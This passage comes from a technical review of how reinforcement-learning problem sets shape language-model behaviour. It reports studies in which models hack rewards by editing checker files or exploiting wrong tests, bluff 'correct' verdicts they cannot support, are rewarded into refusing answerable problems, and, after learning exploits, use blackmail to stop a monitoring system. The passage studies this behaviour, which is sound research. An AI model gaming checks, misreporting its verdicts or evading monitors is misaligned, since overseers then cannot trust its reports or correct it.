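A large share of unanswerable problems reduces accuracy because it can make refusing earn more reward than answering. Let v be the probability, judging from the text of a problem, that it has no answer, and let c be the model's chance of solving it if it has one. The expected reward is v for refusing and (1−v)c for answering, so refusing is better when v exceeds c/(1+c). This threshold is 0.47 for a problem the model would solve 90% of the time and 0.09 for one it would solve 10% of the time. If half the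 training problems were unanswerable and the model couldn't tell which, it would earn the most reward by refusing everything. If 10% were unanswerable, refusing everything would be best only if the model almost never solved the answerable ones. The high refusal rates at 10% are therefore good evidence that three of the models learned to recognise missing information. These models also refused word problems written by people, so they had learned more than the quirks of o3-mini's rewriting.

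The results for factual questions are harder to interpret. All five tests with answerable questions were in mathematics, so they can't rule out that a model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions also refuses many it could answer. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the training problems that o3-mini had rewritten, and only 87% met the criteria, so training probably rewarded some refusals of answerable problems.

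Even a perfect set of this kind teaches a model only to recognise defective problems. On an ordinary problem beyond its ability, a guess still earns more reward on average than a refusal. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a method for models that search for information, addresses this by giving a larger reward for refusing questions that the model seldom answers correctly. It gives a smaller reward when the model refuses too often, because refusing takes less work than searching and can become a habit. *Abstain-R1* (2026) makes indiscriminate refusal less rewarding by giving only 0.3 for refusing an unanswerable problem and the other 0.7 only if the model correctly names the missing information.

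### Bluffing when the checker can confirm only one verdict

Some tasks let a model claim success without proof. For example, a test can show that a program has a bug, but passing tests cannot prove that it has none. In Bottman and Oblomkov's *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), models judged short Python functions. The verdict "buggy" earned a reward of r if the model also gave an input that exposed the bug, and "correct" always earned b, even when the program was buggy. If the model's attempts to expose a bug succeed with probability p, honestly reporting a buggy program earns more on average than calling it correct when pr > b.

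Harder problems lower p, so the same reward can encourage honesty on an easier set and bluffing on a harder one. Bottman and Oblomkov also used a logic task with a similar reward, where p was 0.77 for proofs two levels deep and 0.66 for proofs three levels deep. If r is 1.4 times b, pr/b is 1.08 on the easier task and 0.92 on the harder one. No run that started with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly every time. Three runs on the harder task that started at 0.92 ended with honest verdicts on 20 to 47% of the relevant problems. The starting models for the two tasks had different amounts of fine-tuning, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the gap in p.

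The mix of problems also matters. When the training set includes correct programs, training rightly reinforces the verdict "correct" on them, but the shared weights also make that verdict more likely on buggy ones. In runs just above the threshold, honesty on buggy programs first fell almost to zero and then recovered, except in the one run with only buggy programs, where it rose from the start. Too large a reward for exposing bugs caused the opposite error. With pr/b at 3, two models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct.

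A model that bluffs may still represent the right verdict internally. After honesty collapsed on the easier logic task, a simple classifier fitted before reinforcement learning could still identify the right verdict from the model's activations. At least on that task, training changed the model's reports more than its ability to tell which verdict was right.

### When flawed tasks teach shortcuts

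Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or checker. How hard a problem is to solve honestly affects how strongly GRPO reinforces an exploit. A single exploit gets the same large advantage as a lucky guess on a hard problem if every honest attempt fails, but no advantage if every honest attempt succeeds.

Models may also try exploits more often on hard tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports tests of five finished models on Wordle and two other puzzles that contained deliberate flaws. Most of the models exploited the flaws more often as the puzzles got harder. The tests involved no training, so they show only that hard tasks can give reinforcement learning more exploits to reinforce.

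Models trained on an exploitable task do not always learn to exploit it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) let models edit both the file containing a number puzzle and the file that checked the solution. Under GRPO, only two of eight models learned to exploit this access, while the other six got better at the puzzles.

The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. In about 1.2% of these solutions o4-mini had cheated, typically because it had failed to find an honest solution. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in more than 96% of final test answers, while Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did. In a separate test with 2,000 examples, cheating appeared sooner when a larger share of the examples contained it. This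 fits the view that the starting model supplies the behaviours, since the flawed puzzles rewarded cheating but most of these models needed examples before training made it common.

A checker's mistakes can also do more harm when they repeat across problems. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a very small transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The checker accepted one wrong answer to each problem, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the checker's error rate constant. Before training, about 13% of the answers that would earn a reward were wrong. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5%, and the model's true accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share averaged 16% and accuracy was 84%.

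The difference arises because the problems share weights. When one problem accepts a particular wrong answer, that answer becomes more likely on the others, and when one rejects it, it becomes less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing an error made almost no difference. Whether training made shared errors more common than at the start depended on the learning rate. At the rate used for these figures, the median was below the starting value, but one run with a share of 56% pulled up the average. If the pattern holds in language models, a flaw shared by a whole collection of tasks is more dangerous than the same number of unrelated errors.

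Real training sets contain both kinds of flaw. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes 305 fixes to 114 task repositories during a single training run, although the developers had audited the tasks beforehand. Some public collections leaked the answers, and others included tasks with no problem statement. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), developers had an AI agent search for exploits before training and repaired the tasks until the agent found no more. Such a search can miss flaws that a more capable model discovers later in training.

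### Whether shortcuts spread to other behaviour

Khalifa and colleagues report that cheating learned on number puzzles carried over to ordinary programming benchmarks. The two kinds of task are fairly similar, because the puzzles were already in the form of code with a test.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, looked for a much broader change in behaviour. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions would fail. The prompt described ways to pass without solving the problem. In the runs where the model learned to use these exploits, it used them nearly 100% of the time by the end of training. As the exploits became common, the model also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague.

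Runs that never learned the exploits showed no such increase. This alone is weak evidence, because a model that keeps failing earns little reward, so training may barely have changed it. Runs in which the prompt also said that exploiting the tests was acceptable provide a better comparison. Those models learned the exploits too, but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned them. The wider effects of the same problems and exploits therefore depended on how the prompt presented them.

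The spread to unrelated behaviour also varies across experiments. Other researchers trained open models to exploit programming tasks and found almost no wider misalignment. Their tasks required many different exploits, which the models discovered without being told about them. Either difference might matter, but no experiment described here varied the range of exploits while keeping the model and prompt the same.

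## Predicting from the problem set what training will instil

Before reinforcement learning starts, a developer can sample the model's attempts at the training problems to measure how often a behaviour occurs and whether attempts that contain it succeed more often than others. These two measurements give a simple forecast of which behaviours training will strengthen. The forecast is more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size, and it fails where training on one problem changes how the model answers others.

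### The link between a behaviour and success

As in the earlier calculation for answer length, suppose that an update multiplies the probability of each attempt by 1 + ηA, where A is its advantage and η is small. Let b be 1 for an attempt that contains a check and 0 for one that doesn't. The mean of b is then the frequency of checks, and the update changes it by

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{mean}(b) = \eta\,\mathrm{mean}(bA) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(b, A)$$

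The covariance measures how much checks and high advantages occur together. Here it equals the mean of bA because the advantages in a group average zero.

For example, a model might make eight attempts at one problem, four with a check and four without. Three of the attempts with a check are right, but only one of those without. Half of the eight are right, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. The attempts with a check contribute 3 − 1 = 2 to the sum of bA and the others contribute nothing, so dividing by eight gives a covariance of 0.25. With η = 0.1, checks would rise from 50% to 52.5% of attempts. If all eight attempts were right, the covariance would be zero.

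More generally, let m be the share of attempts with the behaviour, q₁ and q₀ the pass rates with and without it, and p the overall pass rate. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(b, A) = \frac{m(1-m)\,(q_1 - q_0)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

As in Wei and colleagues' account of overthinking, a behaviour needs only to accompany success, not to cause it.

The formula leaves out several features of real training:

- **Clipping.** In the GRPO loss that Wang and colleagues use, a token with a positive advantage stops adding to the gain once its probability has risen by 20%, so a word with a probability of 1% has no further incentive to rise above 1.2% in that update.
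- **Division by answer length.** If checks make attempts longer, this division weakens both the reward for a successful check and the penalty for an unsuccessful one.
- **Spread between problems.** Through the shared weights, an update from one problem also changes the answers to others.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact version by replacing the advantage with ω, the probability of an attempt after the update divided by its probability before. The change in a behaviour's frequency is then exactly Cov(ω, b), a special case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. ω reflects everything the update did, including the effects of clipping and spread between problems. But researchers can calculate ω only after the update, so the equation explains past changes and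 does not forecast a run.

One of their experiments shows that a small feature of the training set can decide which behaviour grows. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, depending on the run. When the suggestions had been right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in testing. When they had been right 10 or 25% of the time, which is no better than chance on four-option questions, wrong suggestions had almost no effect.

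The covariance estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes. Since the equation is an identity, the close match mainly shows that the researchers sampled enough answers. Their second experiment is closer to a forecast. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K and tracked 15 internal features, chosen by their correlation with reward before training. Features that correlated positively with reward generally became stronger, and those that correlated negatively generally became weaker. But these changes levelled off after three to five steps, while accuracy kept improving. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of the early change but not how long it would last.

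### How far and how fast a behaviour can grow

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formula for the end point of training under a penalty for moving away from the base model. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its base probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training pursues it. In the example with eight attempts, the share with a check would then be

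$$\frac{3e^{\beta} + 1}{4e^{\beta} + 4}$$

The share of attempts that contain a check is 50% at β = 0 and approaches 75% as β grows, because three of the four correct attempts contain one. If training only reweights the base model's attempts at a problem, it cannot make a behaviour more common than it already is among the correct attempts.

In Mistral-Small-24B, reflection rose from near zero to about half of answers. That result would stay under this ceiling only if about half of the base model's correct attempts at a typical problem had already contained reflection. Otherwise, reflection must have spread from some problems to others.

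The same reasoning applies to competing solution methods. The model uses a method more often if its pass rate is above average, which raises the average, until only the most accurate method is left. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a controlled study in which a model pretrained on several solution strategies converged on the most accurate one.

An equation for the speed of change appears in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI company's language model with 501 billion parameters. Let π be a behaviour's frequency and L its log-odds, ln(π/(1−π)). Let g be the difference in average reward between attempts with the behaviour and those without it, in standard deviations within a group. Then

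$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where κη is a single constant for the training recipe. In the example, g is 1, because attempts with a check have an average advantage of +0.5 and the others −0.5.

Under simple reweighting, this equation has no factor of π(1−π). In Reflection's version, each sampled instance of a behaviour adds to its log-odds, so a rare behaviour gets less reinforcement. If g stays constant, a behaviour that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10% in Reflection's version, but only about twice as long under simple reweighting.

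### Rare actions and the count of successful groups

Both equations describe average change, so they predict poorly when a run contains only a few successes. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this case with small language models, most with 10.7 million parameters. They trained the models from scratch on text puzzles, so they knew exactly how often the training data showed each action.

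In one puzzle, a player has to open a chest with a key or a hammer. Usually the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In about 5% of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt with the key looks the same in both cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lock has changed is 21% after one failure with the key and 57% after two. If only one move is left, the hammer is the better choice once this probability exceeds 44%.

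The base models copied the hedging in their training games and gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. GRPO training with a reward for solving the puzzle in time then moved these probabilities to 10% and 77%, closer to the best decision in both cases.

Next, the researchers made the switch rarer in the training games. Its frequency among decisions after two failures ranged from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000. None of the 90 runs at 1 in 232 or rarer learned to switch, and reinforcement learning reduced the hammer's small probability by a further quarter to a half.

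Most runs were all-or-nothing. Of 210 runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool on all nine rules tested in 53, on none in 138, and on only some in 19 (each rule pairs an obstacle with its usual tool). In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit from its successes on other rules.

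To predict which runs would learn the switch, the researchers counted groups. A group counts as successful if at least one attempt takes the new action and wins, which here means switching after two or three failures and then solving the puzzle. If a single attempt at problem i does this with probability qᵢ, the group size is N and each problem appears r times, the expected number of successful groups is

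$$D = \sum_i r\left(1 - (1-q_i)^N\right)$$

The researchers estimated every qᵢ from the base model before reinforcement learning. A run's chance of learning the switch was about one in ten with 10 expected successful groups, one in two with about 35, and about nine in ten with 80.

An action that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts appears in about 0.8% of groups of eight, so reaching 35 successful groups takes about 4,400 groups, or 35,000 attempts. A second success in the same group adds little, which explains why the same number of attempts did more in small groups. The table shows results at the most frequent level of switching:

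| Group size and problems | Runs that learned to switch, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Groups of 4 or 16, 102,400 attempts | 9 |
| Groups of 64, 102,400 attempts | 3 |
| Groups of 256, 102,400 attempts on 400 problems | 1 |
| Groups of 256, 1,600 problems shown once | 6 |
| Groups of 256, 400 problems shown eight times | 10 |

Repeating problems worked even better than expected from the count, because the model's chance of success on a problem rose as it practised. Restarting from the base model lost earlier progress. Training succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without restarts, but in only 3 of 10 when the researchers split the same total budget into eight separate runs.

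More training also made the rarer switch learnable. At the level of 1 in 232, where no run had learned it, 15 of 20 runs did with four or eight times the budget. The fitted curve gives 15.1, but the researchers fitted it to 400 runs, apparently including these 20, so the close match is not an independent test. When they left out whole training recipes and predicted them from the others, the predictions worked for recipes between the fitted ones but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes.

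The threshold of 35 depends on the training recipe. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer raised it two- to threefold, and dividing advantages by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, raised it by about half. In all 13 recipes, though, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of successful attempts or the number of distinct problems did.

The count also needs changing before it can apply to checks in mathematics. When the lock has changed, only the new action can succeed, so any success is clear evidence for that action. In mathematics, attempts without a check can succeed too, so a fairer count would include only groups in which some attempts succeed and others fail, and give more weight to groups in which attempts with a check succeed more often.

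The count also gives a rough estimate of how rare an action can be and still be learned in a large run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had about 330,000 groups of 16 attempts. If 35 successful groups were enough for an even chance of learning there too, which nobody has tested, the run would have that chance with an action that succeeded once in 150,000 attempts. But a larger budget is not always practical. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method that rewards only outcomes may need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the base model.

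### How to make a forecast before training

A forecast for a given model and problem set could proceed as follows:

1. Sample each problem many times from the starting model, with the same prompt, temperature and token cap as in training.
2. Record each problem's pass rate, the frequency of each behaviour, and the pass rates of attempts with and without it.
3. Calculate the covariance between each behaviour and the advantage for each problem, then average over the whole set, counting problems with identical rewards as zero.
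4. Estimate how many groups with mixed results will contain a success with the behaviour over the whole run.
5. Repeat the covariance calculation with answer length in place of the behaviour.
6. Write down the expected direction of each change before training starts.

As with answer length, the comparison has to stay within each problem, because a model may check mostly on hard ones.

The number of samples needed depends on how common the behaviour is. If 5% of attempts contain a check, 64 attempts at a problem will include only about three with a check, too few to judge that problem. Across 1,000 problems there will be about 3,200, enough to detect an average difference in pass rate of roughly 2 percentage points between attempts with and without a check.

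Reflection used part of this procedure to teach its model to abstain from questions it could not answer. The starting model rarely abstained, so the team first fine-tuned it on examples, about two-thirds of which were abstentions. In reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. The team sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded questions on which every response earned the same reward. Among the remaining questions with low average rewards, it kept only those with at least one abstention. The model made fewer confident errors as training progressed, while its accuracy on questions it already knew stayed about the same.

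Zeng and colleagues' experiments on the Hard set show how well such a forecast could have worked. Mistral-7B seldom solved these problems and rarely checked its work. Suppose that it checked in 0.1% of attempts and that 4.2% of those succeeded, which was its pass rate on the MATH test problems. With 1,024 groups of eight attempts per step, a successful attempt that included a check would occur only about once every three steps. The forecast would therefore be that reflection would grow slowly at best. That fits the incoherent text that the researchers found, but it gives no reason to expect the answers to become much longer, as they did.

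Zeng and colleagues found that the behaviour counts barely changed in Qwen-2.5-7B. The model already showed the behaviours often and solved many of the problems, so a shortage of successful groups was not the obstacle. Training should have increased checking only if attempts with checks succeeded more often than other attempts at the same problem. Zeng and colleagues did not report that comparison, but the nearly unchanged counts would fit a weak link between checking and success.

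The procedure misses length shift, in which answers grow longer on problems the model already solves. It predicts no change on these problems because it replaces ω with an attempt's own advantage, which leaves out the effect of updates from other problems.

A short pilot run could reveal some of this spread. Researchers would train for perhaps 20 steps, then calculate how the probability of the starting model's answers to easy test problems had changed. If longer answers had gained probability relative to shorter ones, length shift would have begun. The pilot would not show whether the shift would continue, since early trends can level off quickly.

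Reflection saw a trained habit spread in a similar way in a large model. Some of its training tasks required an agent to ask a simulated user for missing information. After training on them, the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and the team had to add penalties to reduce this. Samples from the training tasks alone could have shown that asking questions was correlated with success on those tasks, but not that the model would do it elsewhere.

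### Forecasts compared with training runs

The largest test comes from Reflection, which compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 runs. It made the predictions with a companion equation, in which reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards within groups, and fitted the learning constant on one completed run. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, compared with 0.46 when predictions used only the best reward that the starting model could reach in several tries.

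These figures concern gains in reward, not changes in behaviour. Reflection also reports that its equation correctly predicted whether misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. It says it then suppressed heavy use of templates and unnecessary formatting. It gives no forecasts for verification or backtracking, and does not mention publishing any forecasts before the runs.

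*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) tests how well one can predict which problems a model will get better at. It covers 18 training runs from two starting models with 1.5 billion parameters each, using test problems that the starting models solved less than about 10% of the time. The problems that improved on average were much the same across independent runs from the same starting model. Between the two starting models, however, the correlation was only 0.25, so which problems improve depends heavily on the starting model.

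Signals available before training explained only 30% of the predictable variation in gains for one model and 24% for the other. These signals included the starting model's pass rate, the probability it gave to a correct solution, and a larger model's pass rate. Labels for features such as a problem's topic and number of steps explained just 2%. Such labels are therefore a poor substitute for sampling the model when judging a problem set.

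A single model's gains in an earlier, unrelated run predicted the gains in a new run better than all the advance signals combined. The correlation was 0.52 for one starting model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for the combined signals. This supports the use of pilot runs, although Duan measured accuracy on test problems, not how the models reasoned. More than half of the variation in a single run's gains was neither shared between runs nor due to sampling noise. The training problems, the algorithm and chance could each account for some of it.

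A model's final accuracy is easier to predict than its gain from training. In Duan's study, the advance signals explained 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy, about twice their share for gains. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that base models that solve more test problems within several attempts also do better after reinforcement learning. That relationship is useful for choosing a starting model, but it exists partly because stronger models tend to stay stronger.

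Two other studies come close to testing forecasts of this kind. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring whether a base model ever produces complete solutions and whether it can carry out each step separately, then using these measurements to predict how training will go before seeing any results. In tests on three small models, some versions that could carry out every step reliably still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of fine-tuning on combined steps made large gains possible.

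*PoEM* (2026) predicts the effect of a new reward by combining models already trained on other rewards. Its experiments keep the training prompts fixed, so they do not test whether the method can predict the effect of a new problem set. None of the studies described here publicly registered a forecast of how a problem set would change a large model's reasoning behaviour and then tested it.

### An experiment to separate the three explanations

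All three explanations allow checks to become more frequent during training, so observing growth in one run cannot distinguish them. They differ on what should happen when researchers change the problems, the starting model or the loss:

| Change | If the problems demand checks | If growth is a by-product of the loss | If the base model supplies checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make checks useful, with pass rates unchanged | Checks grow much more | Little difference | Checks grow more, but mainly in models that already check |
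| Raise the starting rate of checks | Models end at similar rates | Little effect on the growth in length | The difference persists |
| Stop dividing the loss by answer length | Little difference | Answers lengthen less | Little difference |

An experiment could combine all three changes. It would use two sets of calculation problems, with an extra number in each problem. In one set, the number would be the sum of the answer's digits, which the model could use to check its result. In the other, it would be an irrelevant page number. The researchers would adjust the calculations to keep the two sets' pass rates similar from the start of training to the end.

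Researchers would fine-tune two copies of the same base model on the same solutions, adding checks to the solutions for only one copy, and select versions with equal accuracy. They would then train each copy on each problem set under both losses, making eight conditions with the same token cap. Finally, they would test the models on new problems without any extra number to see whether the habit carried over.

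If checks grew only on the set with digit sums and both copies ended up checking at similar rates, the problems would be determining how often the model checks. If checks became common only in the copy that had started with them, even after training levelled off, the starting model would matter more. If answers lengthened equally on both sets but much less without the division by length, the loss would be the main cause of the added length. The problems could also determine how often the model checks while the loss determines how much it writes.

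Each condition would need several runs because, in the puzzle experiments, identical settings near the threshold could produce either a model that always switched or one that never did. If both outcomes were equally likely, two runs of the same condition would differ half the time. With only one run per condition, a researcher could mistake this chance difference for an effect of the problem set.
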